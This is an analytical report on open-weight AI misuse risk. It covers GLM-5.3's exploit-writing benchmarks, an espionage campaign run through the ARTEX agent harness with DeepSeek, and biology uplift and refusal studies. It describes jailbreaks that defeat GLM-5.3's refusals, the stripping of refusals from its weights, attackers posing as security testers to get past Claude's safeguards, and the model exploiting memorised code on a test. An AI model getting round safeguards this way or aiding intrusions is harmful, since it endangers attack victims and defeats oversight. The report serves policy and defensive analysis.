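After Z.ai published the model's weights, screening, monitoring and identity checks applied only to customers of its own service. The only safeguard included in the download was the model's trained refusals. According to Axios, Z.ai acknowledged in a post on X that it could not control how people used or modified the model once the weights were public.

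Early access for security partners could have a more lasting effect, because a flaw they find and repair stays repaired whatever model an attacker uses later. But someone has to confirm each flaw, write a repair and get users to install it, and 11 days is very little time for that. Z.ai says its GLM models have found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them serious or critical. That total covers several models and counts flaws whether or not they have been repaired.

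The delay also did not cover GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller version with 320 billion weights, whose weights Z.ai released while the main model's were still pending. Anthropic later gave Flash public information about two flaws, one in Chrome, and the model combined them into a working exploit. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (2026) that this took 20 minutes of a person's attention and eight hours of computing, and cost $20.40 at Z.ai's prices.

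Z.ai released Flash under the MIT licence, as it had GLM-5.2. The licence lets people use and change a model for almost any purpose if they keep the copyright notice. Z.ai had not announced the main model's licence at launch. A clause against misuse could discourage a company from openly selling an attack service built on GLM-5.3, but it would do little to deter criminals, who already risk prison for breaking into computers and are unlikely to worry about breaching a contract. Meta's ban on military use had the same weakness.

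Outside tests came too late to affect the decision to release the weights. CAISI published its assessment on September 17, more than three weeks after the release, and Anthropic published its own on September 29. Japan's AI Safety Institute, a government body, reported on October 2 that advanced exploit-writing had spread to open-weight models only to a limited extent. It had tested GLM-5.2, although GLM-5.3 had been available for more than five weeks when the report came out.

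### Comparing the tests

The Japanese institute tested GLM-5.3 later that month (日本時事新聞, *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価*, 2026). *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) presents Anthropic's tests. Irregular, an AI security company, ran simulated attacks on networks (Help Net Security, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*). The main results from these tests and Z.ai's own were as follows.

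| Tester | Test | GLM-5.3 | Closed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | CyberGym: find known flaws, 1,507 tasks | 84.5% | Mythos 5: 83.8% |
| Z.ai | ExploitBench: 41 flaws, results of three runs combined | 54.4% of the credit | Mythos 5: 78.0% |
| Z.ai | ExploitGym: write working exploits, 869 tasks, six hours each | 130 tasks | Mythos 5: 247 tasks |
| Japan's AI Safety Institute | ExploitBench: one run per flaw | 52.1% of the credit | Opus 4.8: 32.6% |
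| Anthropic | ExploitBench: full exploits only | 50 of 410 attempts | Mythos Preview: 56 of 410 |
| Anthropic | Internal test: seize control of a program, 100 tasks | 4% | Mythos Preview: 6% |
| Irregular | Multi-stage attacks on simulated networks | 3 of 13 scenarios | GPT-6 Astra: 9 of 10, on a different set |

Z.ai's table calls its Anthropic model Fable 5, while press reports name Mythos 5. The two share an underlying model.

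GLM-5.3's 0.7-point lead over Mythos 5 on CyberGym means little, because with 1,507 tasks, chance alone could move a score of 84.5 per cent by almost 2 points in either direction. Every model in Z.ai's table scored between 77 and 85 per cent, so the test hardly separates them any more. On the two exploit-writing tests, GLM-5.3 beat Opus 4.8 but was clearly behind Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Those two also gained more from extra time. When Z.ai raised the time limit on ExploitGym from two hours to six, GLM-5.3 solved 25 more tasks and Mythos 5 solved 66 more.

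The result of a marginal-risk assessment would also depend on the choice of test. On CyberGym, GLM-5.3 beat the best other open-weight model in Z.ai's table, a version of DeepSeek V4 Pro, by 1.2 points. On ExploitBench, it beat Kimi K3 by 22 points. A company that measured only the ability to find flaws could call this release a small step, even though it was a very large one in the ability to exploit them.

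Z.ai chose which results to publish, but the Japanese institute came close to reproducing its ExploitBench score. In the institute's first run, GLM-5.3 scored 0.61 points out of 16, well below GLM-5.2, because it submitted nothing for grading on 32 of the 41 tasks. The score rose to 8.34 after the institute changed three settings that controlled how the model reasoned and how much of its earlier reasoning it got back at each step. GLM-5.3 reached the highest level of control on eight tasks, compared with none for GLM-5.2 and one for Opus 4.8, though the institute did not rerun Opus 4.8 with the new settings.

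An attacker who gets a poor result can change the settings too, as often as he likes. A low score from a single set-up is therefore weak evidence that an open-weight model is safe.

Anthropic's comparison with Mythos Preview attracted the most attention. GLM-5.3 produced a full exploit in 12 per cent of attempts and Mythos Preview in 14 per cent. GLM-5.3 produced 50 full exploits, and chance alone could change that number by about 13 in either direction if Anthropic repeated the test, so a difference of six exploits is too small to show which model is better. The difference between 4 and 6 per cent on the internal test is also too small, although Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash both scored zero on that test.

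That is good evidence that the two models are close at one kind of work, but it doesn't show that they are equal in general. ExploitBench uses known flaws and tests each exploit only on Chrome's V8 component. The Japanese institute notes that a real browser has further protections, including a sandbox that isolates the code, so controlling V8 does not by itself give an attacker control of the computer.

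Fasano and colleagues also had researchers work with GLM-5.3 on previously unreported flaws. In one session, Kumari writes, the model found several in a browser's JavaScript engine and combined them into an exploit that could read a user's files when they opened a malicious page. This is closer to a real attack, but experts were guiding the model, and a few successful sessions cannot show how often a less skilled attacker would succeed.

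Irregular's scenarios come closer to a whole break-in. They draw on real incidents, and the model has to choose a route, carry out steps that depend on one another and recover when something fails. GLM-5.3 completed three of the 13 scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular has recorded for an open-weight model. Qazinform's *Chinese AI model raises cybersecurity concerns in new tests* reports that leading closed models had completed 9 of 10 and 12 of 12 scenarios in separate tests. The completion rates are not comparable because the scenarios differed, but the gap is probably too large for that difference to explain fully.

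CAISI's assessment falls between Anthropic's and Irregular's. CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking so far and placed it around four months behind the leading American systems, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*.

Memorized code may have inflated some of these scores. In another test, Irregular planted flaws in open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In roughly 80 per cent of the successful runs that Irregular examined, GLM-5.3 used code it had reconstructed from memory, which can reveal what Irregular changed. Irregular has seen closed models do this too, so it need not distort comparisons between models. But it makes the scores a less reliable guide to how well GLM-5.3 would do against a bank's private software, which it has never seen. Memorized code would still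 help in an attack on well-known software that the victim hasn't updated.

### Who benefits from a high score

Anthropic stood to gain from showing that an open-weight competitor was dangerous, as it had with its drone and location tests. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* adds that Anthropic was considering a stock market listing. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had a similar interest when he warned on August 17 that open-weight models with such hacking skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape".

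Z.ai also benefits if GLM-5.3 looks capable, because high scores attract customers. Its agreement with Anthropic about the model's ability is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between rivals usually is. The results from CAISI and the Japanese institute deserve more weight because neither sells a model.

The companies disagree about whether publishing the model was wise. Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai argues small security teams and open-source developers should have advanced defensive tools, which a few closed companies would otherwise control. Z.ai also offered to scan open-source projects for flaws. It did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about Irregular's findings, according to The Straits Times.

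Z.ai's argument is strongest for people the closed companies would never select as partners. But a small team that maintains a program in its spare time may need weeks to fix a flaw that an attacker can exploit in a day. Z.ai could have given such teams access through its service for several months before publishing the weights.

### How the safeguards held up

Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of simulated attempts, and that the same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. They also modified GLM-5.3's weights to remove most of its refusals. Tom's Hardware reports that the original model refused harmful requests about as often as Anthropic's models, while the modified one refused 6 per cent of them. The modified model kept most of its ordinary abilities, and making it was cheap. Other people released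 their own modified copies within days of the model's release.

Irregular used the official version and met no refusals in its 13 scenarios. The most likely explanation is that GLM-5.3, like GLM-5.2 in CAISI's test, mainly refuses requests that sound malicious.

Anthropic blames "lax safeguards" for much of the added danger, but Z.ai's decision to publish the weights mattered most. The criticism is fair for the version that Z.ai hosts, where better filters would stop some people. It is less convincing for downloaded copies, because a determined user could have removed stronger refusals too.

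### 140 days

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026. If August 25 is the right date for GLM-5.3's weights, the interval was

23 + 31 + 30 + 31 + 25 = 140 days

counting the rest of April, the three full months and 25 days of August. Had Z.ai waited the full two weeks, it would have been 143. CAISI's estimate of around four months is similar, though it compares GLM-5.3 with American models on several tests.

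The 140 days are a fair estimate of how long Anthropic's restrictions kept Mythos Preview's skill at exploiting V8 from people the company had not approved. That estimate is probably too short for longer attacks. Irregular had begun to see progress like GLM-5.3's in closed models with GPT-5.2, which came out in December 2025, about eight months before GLM-5.3's weights were released.

Z.ai published GLM-5.2 on day 70, halfway through the interval. From then on, other people had the base model on their own computers, and it needed only extra training to match Mythos Preview on ExploitBench. Anthropic had no influence over when somebody would do that training. An estimate of preparation time based on the best open-weight model's current score can therefore be much too long.

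In August, attackers caught up with what Anthropic had in April. Anthropic had since moved on to Mythos 5, which scored almost 24 points higher than GLM-5.3 on Z.ai's own run of ExploitBench. But the April level of capability may be enough to attack a company with software it hasn't updated since then.

### The price of a private copy

GLM-5.3 is as large as its predecessor. Even with each weight rounded to 4 bits, it takes up about 377 gigabytes, and Tom's Hardware stresses that an altered copy needs a lot of hardware to run at a useful speed. These requirements probably exclude most casual misusers. Flash is smaller but still takes up about 160 gigabytes at the same precision.

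For anyone who can rent or buy the hardware, running the model is not the main expense of an attack. The Japanese institute estimated that all 41 ExploitBench tasks took about 74 hours and would cost $679 at Z.ai's prices, or roughly $85 for each of the eight tasks on which GLM-5.3 reached the highest level. An attacker with a private copy would pay for chips instead, and his cost per exploit would depend on how fully he used them.

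An attacker may also use someone else's hardware. The Japanese institute cites reports of attackers who took over a victim's cloud account and ran an open-weight model there. The victim is left with the bill, and the attacker's requests don't pass through any AI company's servers.

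## Cyberattacks run on DeepSeek

On October 17, 2026, a Chinese espionage group began a hacking campaign in which a language model did much of the work. The group mostly used DeepSeek, though it could have downloaded GLM-5.3, whose weights Z.ai had published less than eight weeks earlier. CrowdStrike, a US security company, disclosed the campaign on October 29 in *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026). It calls the group Vapor Panda and has tracked it since 2021.

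Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* reports that Vapor Panda attacked more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries over 11 days. The targets included foreign ministries on several continents, American defence and semiconductor companies, and telecom providers. The group ran the campaign from a single server with ARTEX, software that lets a language model direct hacking tools. CrowdStrike had never seen the group use AI to break into networks before.

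### What the operator left to the model

ARTEX, which iTnews describes as a harness, does not include a model. The user connects one, and ARTEX gives it a command line, a shared record of discoveries and a planner that divides an intrusion into tasks. Several agents, each running on that model, then work on the tasks at the same time.

A human operator picked Vapor Panda's targets and set the goals. The agents decided which commands to run, read the results and tried another route when one failed. The operator gave them instructions in Chinese at decision points. The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026) reports that in one case he told the agents to find Windows machines that did not have CrowdStrike's security software.

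The operator also supplied information the model could not have worked out. For an attack on a Greek government body, he gave the agent a file taken from the body's mail server in 2022, containing authentication keys that had probably never been replaced. He later added another key, which he said came from a 2024 leak. The agent used these keys to read officials' email and reach the internal network. Without the stolen files, the attack would have been much harder even for a model that was very good at hacking.

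The agents' main contribution was speed. In *China-backed threat group used agentic AI pentesting tool* (Kapko, 2026), Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike says that human hackers typically enter up to 40 commands an hour, while ARTEX could exceed 1,500. The extra commands do not bring a proportional increase in progress. Investigators at Google's security company Mandiant found in other cases that ARTEX works by trial and error and leaves hundreds of log entries behind. Still, an operator who does not have to type each command can attack many organisations at once.

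Kaspersky, a Russian security company, found a similar division of labour in a separate campaign against educational institutions in Africa and Latin America. The attackers broke in by hand, spent about a day exploring the network, and then installed a program that received commands from a language model. The model took three to four days to compromise the network's main administrator accounts.

None of these attacks was fully autonomous. Rohit Nambiar, who contributed to Google's report on ARTEX, told iTnews there was "no evidence" of attacks without a human in the loop. He also called the attackers in Google's cases unsophisticated, but that description does not fit Vapor Panda, which was spying on governments long before it used AI. Meyers says the techniques were familiar and only the speed and scale were new.

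### Two hundred targets and nine confirmed intrusions

CyberScoop reported in its headline that the group compromised 140 targets. CrowdStrike had told Kapko that about 70 per cent of the targets were either confirmed victims or cases where it had moderate confidence that an intrusion had succeeded. Seventy per cent of 200 is 140, so the headline figure includes suspected compromises as well as confirmed ones.

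CrowdStrike confirmed that the group was active inside the networks of nine organisations, where it installed a backdoor, a program that lets an intruder return. It also saw the group try passwords across many accounts at 12 or more other organisations, but this doesn't show that the group got in. The true number of victims is probably higher than nine, because CrowdStrike cannot look inside every network on the attackers' list.

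The 140 could also be too high. CrowdStrike recovered transcripts of the agents' work, and an analyst who took the agents' claims of success at face value would count break-ins that never happened. Infosecurity Magazine's *ARTEX Offensive AI Tool Activity Far Exceeds Reported Campaigns* cites research by Check Point, another security company, which found that ARTEX agents still fail and hallucinate successes.

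Reports of another ARTEX campaign differ on whether a figure of 2,250 refers to successful breaches or attempts. In October, a group that Microsoft calls Storm-0940 used ARTEX against customers of ConnectWise, a maker of IT management software. The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* says the attack gave access to more than 2,250 customer environments. iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide* describes the 2,250 as attempts and says the security company Huntress found at least 162 compromised.

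Almost everything known about Vapor Panda's campaign comes from CrowdStrike. Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike* (2026) notes that the company cited no confirmation from a government or a victim. A Greek official has since said that a known Chinese group attacked the country's foreign ministry, but the newspaper Proto Thema inferred the link to Vapor Panda in *Οι Κινέζοι χάκερ Vapor Panda πίσω από την κυνβερνοεπίθεση στο ΥΠΕΞ*. CrowdStrike does not name the Greek organisation.

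CrowdStrike also sells protection against such attacks. The National Law Review reproduces its advice to victims, which includes installing software such as CrowdStrike's Falcon sensor. The day after the report came out, the company announced that it was expanding its threat-hunting service across AI. This commercial interest is a reason to rely more on the nine confirmed intrusions than on the 140, but not to think CrowdStrike invented the campaign. Microsoft, Google and the FBI have all reported other attackers using ARTEX. CrowdStrike's count of AI-run attacks, which rose from about 45 in September to 126 in October, needs similar caution, since a company that has just learned to recognise ARTEX will find more of it.

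### What Anthropic could see

A year earlier, a Chinese state-sponsored group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002 had run a similar campaign on Claude. Security Today's *AI Used as Part of Sophisticated Espionage Campaign* (2025) describes how the group manipulated Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, into trying to break into roughly 30 organisations in September 2025. BISI's *AI in State-Directed Influence* notes that people again set the strategy. Only a few of the attempts succeeded, according to SOCRadar's *Rise of the AI-Driven Espionage Engine*.

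Anthropic noticed the activity on its own service, banned the accounts, notified affected organisations and published a report on the campaign in November 2025. CrowdStrike, which could not observe Vapor Panda this way, relied on evidence from victims' networks and on a mistake by the attackers, whose ARTEX server intermittently exposed their tools, target files and transcripts to outsiders.

| What a cooperating developer can do | What happened with Vapor Panda |
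|---|---|
| Spot an attack from the requests, perhaps before it reaches every target | CrowdStrike saw activity once the attacks had begun |
| Read the attacker's instructions and the model's answers | CrowdStrike recovered transcripts only because the server exposed them |
| Warn every organisation that appears in the requests | CrowdStrike could identify only the targets in the evidence it had |
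| Close the account and make the attacker start again | There is no public sign that anyone did, and the campaign was still active on October 30 |
| Use payment and login records to trace the user | CrowdStrike relied on links to the group's known infrastructure |
| Improve the filters against the next attacker | An attacker with a private copy can ignore any new filters |

The developer's view of an attack is valuable mainly because it covers all the victims at once. A ministry without modern security software has no security company watching its machines and may not know that anyone has broken in. If the attacker uses Claude, Anthropic may still see the ministry's name in the requests.

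Monitoring has limits, though. GTG-1002 got into several organisations before Anthropic stopped it. More recently, The Straits Times' *China’s hackers use DeepSeek for attacks, researchers say* reported that another Chinese group, Slime22, used Claude Code to move around inside a Taiwanese technology company's systems. The group got past Claude's safeguards by posing as an engineer testing the company's security. The researchers found the case, and Anthropic did not answer questions about it.

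Defenders have also found partial replacements for a developer's records. Censys, a company that scans the internet, found 1,465 computers with an ARTEX control panel open to the public. About 650 of them were in two blocks of identically configured hosting, so there were far fewer separate users than computers. Amazon set up decoy computers and captured records from ARTEX agents that attacked them. Vapor Panda's exposed server was therefore less unusual than it first appears. But unlike a Claude customer, who cannot hide requests from Anthropic, an attacker can hide a control panel after learning that somebody is looking for it.

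### Where DeepSeek was running

The public evidence does not establish whether Vapor Panda ran DeepSeek on its own computers or paid for access through an API. Korea JoongAng Daily's *China-linked hackers target Korean foreign policy organizations using AI tools* says the group may have reduced its costs by running models in its own environment, but does not confirm that it did.

If the group used DeepSeek's own service, DeepSeek had the requests and could have closed the account, and other governments could at least press it to do more to prevent misuse. If the group rented the model from a hosting company elsewhere, that company may still have useful records, and a court in its country might be able to demand them.

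If Vapor Panda ran its own copy, neither remedy is available. The only full record of the requests would be on computers the attackers control.

An earlier case shows that attackers who use an open-weight model do not always run it privately. In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency team reported LameHug, malware linked to the Russian group APT28. Infosecurity Magazine's *MITRE* explains that the malware contained only plain-language descriptions of tasks. It sent these to an open-weight Alibaba model through Hugging Face's service, and the model turned them into commands. Although anyone could download the model, Hugging Face could in principle have seen the requests and refused them, leaving this version of the malware with no commands to run.

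A host would not necessarily have noticed Vapor Panda. In one intrusion, ARTEX's planning agents read about 1.4 billion tokens. Even spread evenly over all 11 days, that is

1,400 million ÷ 11 ≈ 127 million tokens a day

which is a lot of text, but large companies that use AI to write software also send a lot of text. The host would have to look at the content. Honest security testers use tools like ARTEX too, so the giveaway would be the targets, since very few people have permission to test the foreign ministries of several countries.

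### Why hackers choose DeepSeek

TeamT5, a Taiwanese research firm, had already found Chinese state-affiliated hackers using DeepSeek. In August 2026 its researchers told Bloomberg, in a report carried by The Straits Times, that they had obtained scripts and logs from several groups. One group, Grimfengxi, used DeepSeek to write exploits. Teleboyi used it to collect 1,000 internet addresses and map a company's domains. Huapi attacked a Taiwanese company's email system with a Chinese model that was probably DeepSeek.

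TeamT5 says that such groups have more than doubled their attacks since they began handing routine work to AI. AI may not be the only reason, and TeamT5 cannot always tell which model a group used.

Its chief analyst, Charles Li, said that DeepSeek is fairly powerful and has "very low cyber guardrails". Hackers want Western models too, he said, but have to work much harder to get round their safeguards. The researchers also said that DeepSeek is cheap to run and easy to customise. They had seen no attacks that used Kimi K3, which they considered more powerful but believed was too expensive for hackers to run.

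There was little evidence about Kimi K3 in August, since its weights had been due only at the end of July. But the FBI later found much the same preference. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX*, the FBI said in a November 13 alert that DeepSeek's Flash models, its smaller and cheaper line, dominate on the ARTEX servers that attackers control. The FBI attributes this to the models' balance of capability and cost, and to their lack of visible guardrails when the user describes the work as security testing. Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 had both been available for months by then, and ARTEX can use either family of models.

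Price matters because a single intrusion can use many tokens. Vapor Panda used 1.4 billion in one. At a hypothetical price of 10 cents per million input tokens, that intrusion would cost $140, and at $2 it would cost $2,800. Two hundred such intrusions would cost $28,000 or $560,000. The real bill was probably lower, because most targets would have needed less work and hosts often charge less for text that a model has already processed. Check Point found attackers running large campaigns through ARTEX for a few hundred dollars.

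An intelligence service could afford either model, but it has little reason to pay more if the cheaper one is good enough. An attacker does not need the most capable model to exploit keys that nobody has changed since 2022. In the formula u = c − k, a stronger model adds little to *c* when the target is this poorly secured, while its price raises *k* for every target. A group with one well-defended target might choose the stronger model.

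The lag is harder to use as a measure of preparation time because the laboratory estimates concern the best open-weight models, while the attackers in these cases mostly used cheaper ones. Defenders may have longer than the tests suggest before attackers routinely use the strongest published models, but they may have no time left to prepare for attacks where a cheap model is already good enough.

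### Attackers who use American models anyway

Li's account fits the substitution argument. Several other cases fit it less well, because some attackers kept using American models even though DeepSeek was free to download.

Slime22 used Claude. The security company CyCraft found that a Chinese start-up had consulted ChatGPT during an attack on a Western think tank. The start-up wanted to build a tool to decrypt messages copied from an employee's computer. It has about ten people and sells hacking software, and its customers included at least four hacking groups. In late September and early October 2026, a Chinese-speaking attacker used ARTEX with Claude to attack South Korean financial institutions and stole personal data on about 67,000 people.

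These were separate attackers, and no case documents a group moving to DeepSeek after Anthropic or OpenAI banned it. Vapor Panda is not an example either, since CrowdStrike had not seen it use AI before. The evidence shows that attackers use both kinds of model, but not how many switched because of safeguards.

The continued use of Claude and ChatGPT suggests that they offer some attackers more than DeepSeek does. If DeepSeek were just as useful to Slime22, it would have had little reason to invent a cover story for Claude, though it may also have used Claude out of habit or because it already had a subscription. Better safeguards on Claude could have denied Slime22 that extra value.

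Vapor Panda also used a second commercial model, which CrowdStrike could not identify. An attacker might use a cheap model for most of the work and a better one for the difficult steps, much as Brown and colleagues did in their tests of combined models. If the second model was American, its developer may have had a partial record of the attack and could have cut off access to that model, but Vapor Panda could still have used DeepSeek for the rest.

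ARTEX also makes it easier to switch models. According to iTnews, its documentation suggests that it can connect to models from Anthropic and OpenAI, or to any service that accepts requests in OpenAI's format. If one company bans a user, that user can connect another model and keep the same tools, plan and record of the victim's network. The new model may be worse, but the attacker does not have to restart the intrusion. This makes bans less effective against everyone who uses such software, including people who would once have given up.

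Stolen accounts make bans even less effective. Amazon's decoys recorded a campaign in which attackers stole keys to AI services and used them to run the model that searched for more keys. When a provider closes an abused account, the customer whose key was stolen loses access and the thief switches to another key. A group with a good supply of stolen keys also doesn't have to pay for the model, so TeamT5's explanation for the absence of Kimi K3, its price, would not apply to that group.

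### Withdrawing ARTEX

A GitHub user called Autumn-27 released ARTEX in July 2026 and took the code down on October 8, after reports of abuse. Autumn-27 denied any part in the attacks and said the tool was only for authorised testing. Vapor Panda first used it nine days after the code was taken down. Other people had already copied it, and it remains available in modified versions and a commercial edition called ARTEX PRO.

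The withdrawal failed because copies were still available, which is also why Runway could not recall Stable Diffusion 1.5. It may have deterred a few casual users, but people with minimal expertise can still find a copy of ARTEX, and the FBI says it lets them run complex attacks. South Korean police arrested seven suspects over attacks, mostly carried out with ARTEX, on more than 90 organisations.

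The software writes its own name into files and accounts on the victim's system, and CrowdStrike has published a list of these traces. A company can search for them whichever model the attacker connected, at least until someone edits a copy of the software so that it no longer leaves them.

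## Biological weapons: what an unmonitored model would add

A company that finds ARTEX on its network can shut the intruders out, replace its passwords and restore its files, usually within days or weeks, but nobody can undo an epidemic this way. In 2020, mass vaccinations in Europe and America began about eleven months after the coronavirus's genetic sequence was published, which was exceptionally fast. A lag of a few months between closed and open-weight models may give defenders time to repair a browser, but very little time to develop a vaccine.

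Fraud and hacking also do their damage in many separate pieces, whereas one successful biological attack could kill a very large number of people. What matters most is therefore the chance that anyone succeeds even once. If *n* people try and each succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, that chance is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose 100 people try over several years, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is then about 9.5 per cent. If an AI model makes each of them 1.4 times as likely to succeed, that rises to about 13 per cent, although each person's own chance is still only 0.14 per cent. If the model also persuades another 100 people to try, it rises to about 24 per cent. Nobody knows how many people would really try or how likely each would be to succeed, and each person's chance may be far lower than in this example. But the example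 shows why a modest amount of help, which would hardly matter for most crimes, could matter here.

### A trial with 153 novices

The factor of 1.4 comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), the largest public experiment on whether AI helps beginners in a biology laboratory. The researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks' experience of the relevant laboratory work. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI models as well as the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet with AI tools blocked.

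The participants worked alone in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for 39 four-hour sessions in the summer of 2025. Staff taught them laboratory safety and nothing else about the work. Together, the five tasks resembled making a virus from its known genetic sequence, with a harmless virus as a stand-in. The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks, and the staff who judged the samples did not know who had used AI.

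| | AI and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Rate the team had assumed when planning | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Rate that outside forecasters expected | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| Completed the cell culture task | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Completed the cell culture task, regular attenders only | 79.7% | 62.5% |

AI users did no better on the main measure, but so few people in either group finished that the true success rate with AI could plausibly be anywhere from about a quarter of the rate without it to 2.6 times that rate. If AI had doubled the odds of success, an experiment of this size would have had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting the effect.

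After seeing the results, the team pooled all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI makes success at a typical task of this kind 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. An analysis chosen afterwards is weaker evidence than one chosen in advance, and this range includes the possibility of no effect. The 1.4 also can't be multiplied by itself for every step of a longer process, since the same model gives 1.32 for the three core tasks together.

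AI seemed to help people get further, though it did not help more of them finish. A larger share of the AI group reached 21 of the 22 stages into which the team divided the work. AI users also finished the cell culture task about six days earlier.

The models were good at giving step-by-step instructions, but for another task they often suggested the wrong genetic sequences and materials, and a beginner could not easily spot the errors. People who used the models more did no better at cell culture. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because videos show how to do the physical steps. Between the second and eighth weeks, AI users became less convinced that AI was helping them, while people without AI became more convinced that it would have helped.

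### Models from 2025 and models from 2026

The participants used closed models, including Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3, with the safety classifiers switched off. The results are therefore a reasonable guide to what a novice could get from an open-weight model of similar ability. In OpenAI's own tests, a retrained gpt-oss performed close to o3 in biology. Someone with a private copy of gpt-oss would probably get modest help with laboratory work, but possibly not enough to turn failure into success. Tracking down the remaining copies of models from that period would probably not reduce the biological risk by much.

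The same may not hold for later models. GLM-5.2, downloadable since June 2026, matches the general ability of a closed model that came out after the trial ended. Hong and colleagues mention newer AI tools for biology that make fewer mistakes with genetic data, the weakest area for the trial's models. They also expect novices to get better at using AI, and warn against treating their results as a worst-case estimate. A real attacker could take longer than the trial's eight weeks and might have some training. There appears to be no comparable trial with experienced biologists.

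The trial was easier than a real attempt in other ways. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory, did not have to find suppliers, and worked on tasks that the team had separated and partly simplified. The completion rates therefore overstate what a lone novice could do at home. These advantages do not show whether the ratio between the two groups is too high or too low.

The main evidence about newer models is what their developers say about them. Anthropic has one biological threshold for helping people recreate known weapons and a higher one for helping to create novel weapons. It treats Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, as having reached the first but not the second. This is a decision about what safeguards the model needs, and it does not prove that a novice could use the model to make a weapon.

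Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that Opus 4 and Sonnet 4.5, both from 2025, tested well below the level at which they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous research. Anthropic no longer gives that assurance about its current models, and it restricts a wide range of biology questions on Fable 5 as a precaution. Its view of the 2025 models fits the trial fairly well, so any disagreement concerns models that nobody has tested in a public trial of this kind.

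### If biology followed the same lag

Suppose that Opus 5.5 is the first model that can give a novice meaningful help with a known weapon, and that open-weight models are 4 to 7 months behind in biology, as UK AISI found them to be in hacking. Open-weight models that give the same help would then become available to download between January and April 2027. The date would be sooner if an earlier closed model had already reached that level, and later if Anthropic is being overcautious about Opus 5.5.

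The assumption about the lag is the weakest. UK AISI measured hacking with tasks that a computer can grade, and open-weight developers have trained their models heavily on similar work. The lag in biology could be quite different.

Open-weight models may already be closer to closed models in written science than in hacking. CAISI gave several models GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics. GLM-5.2 scored 91.4 per cent and Opus 4.8 scored 90.9, with margins of error of about two points, whereas Opus 4.8 was far ahead at writing exploits. On a test of harder short-answer science problems, GLM-5.2 scored 74.5 and Opus 4.8 scored 79.5, a difference that could also be due to chance. But scores this high leave little room for a difference in ability to show, and Hong and colleagues found that good exam results translated poorly into help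 with laboratory work.

The Next Web reports that SaferAI, a safety non-profit, found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 on tests of hacking and biology. The estimate is too vague to give a date, and it again describes test results rather than success in a laboratory.

Developers could lengthen the lag by filtering the training data, as *Deep Ignorance* did with small models. Distillation, which trains a model on a leading model's answers, could shorten it. According to Anthropic's own experiments, a model trained this way can gain dangerous biological abilities even when few of the answers concern biology. If that is right, blocking biology questions on Claude does not keep those abilities out of a competitor's distilled model, because much of the ability transfers through general reasoning. Anthropic is campaigning against distillation of its models, so independent confirmation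 would be useful.

### What the models agree to answer

An attacker who prefers not to modify a model also needs one that will answer. CAISI put sensitive biological questions to GLM-5.2 and found that it complied more often and in more detail than the American models tested, but less often than the other Chinese models. Well-known tricks for getting round refusals often made its answers less detailed.

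CAISI tested the American models as released to the public, with filters on, and GLM-5.2 as someone would run it privately, without filters. This is the right comparison for an attacker choosing between them, but it cannot show which model is more cautious by training. CAISI also graded the answers for detail, not correctness. A detailed answer can still be wrong, and many of the genetic sequences that models suggested in the trial were.

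SaferAI's result was starker, with GLM-5.2 refusing none of the hacking tasks and none of the biology tasks that had both good and bad uses. Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test. The two sets of results need not conflict, because the testers used different requests. Many of SaferAI's biology tasks could have come from an honest researcher, so refusing would not always have been better.

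On *RefusalBench*, a set of prompts about biological research, the refusal rates of 19 leading models ranged from 0.1 to 94.6 per cent in May 2026. Three of the models did not refuse even the 15 prompts that the benchmark's makers thought every model should refuse. The developer's country did not predict how often a model refused, although the sample had only one European model. Refusal rates did vary by developer, and the odds of a refusal were about 21 times higher through Anthropic's service, with a plausible range of 6 to 78 on the more cautious calculation.

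Almost all of Anthropic's refusals carried the same policy code, which suggests that they came more from the service around the model than from its weights. Comparing Claude's refusals with GLM-5.2's therefore mostly means comparing a guarded service with a bare model.

A high refusal rate isn't necessarily good, since a model that refused everything would score 100 per cent and be useless for developing vaccines. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* describes a test that counts both dangerous requests answered and harmless requests refused. SecureBio found that a model can refuse more dangerous requests without refusing more harmless ones. It found the strongest safeguards in a few capable closed models, but expects those safeguards to give little practical security if equally capable open-weight models answer freely.

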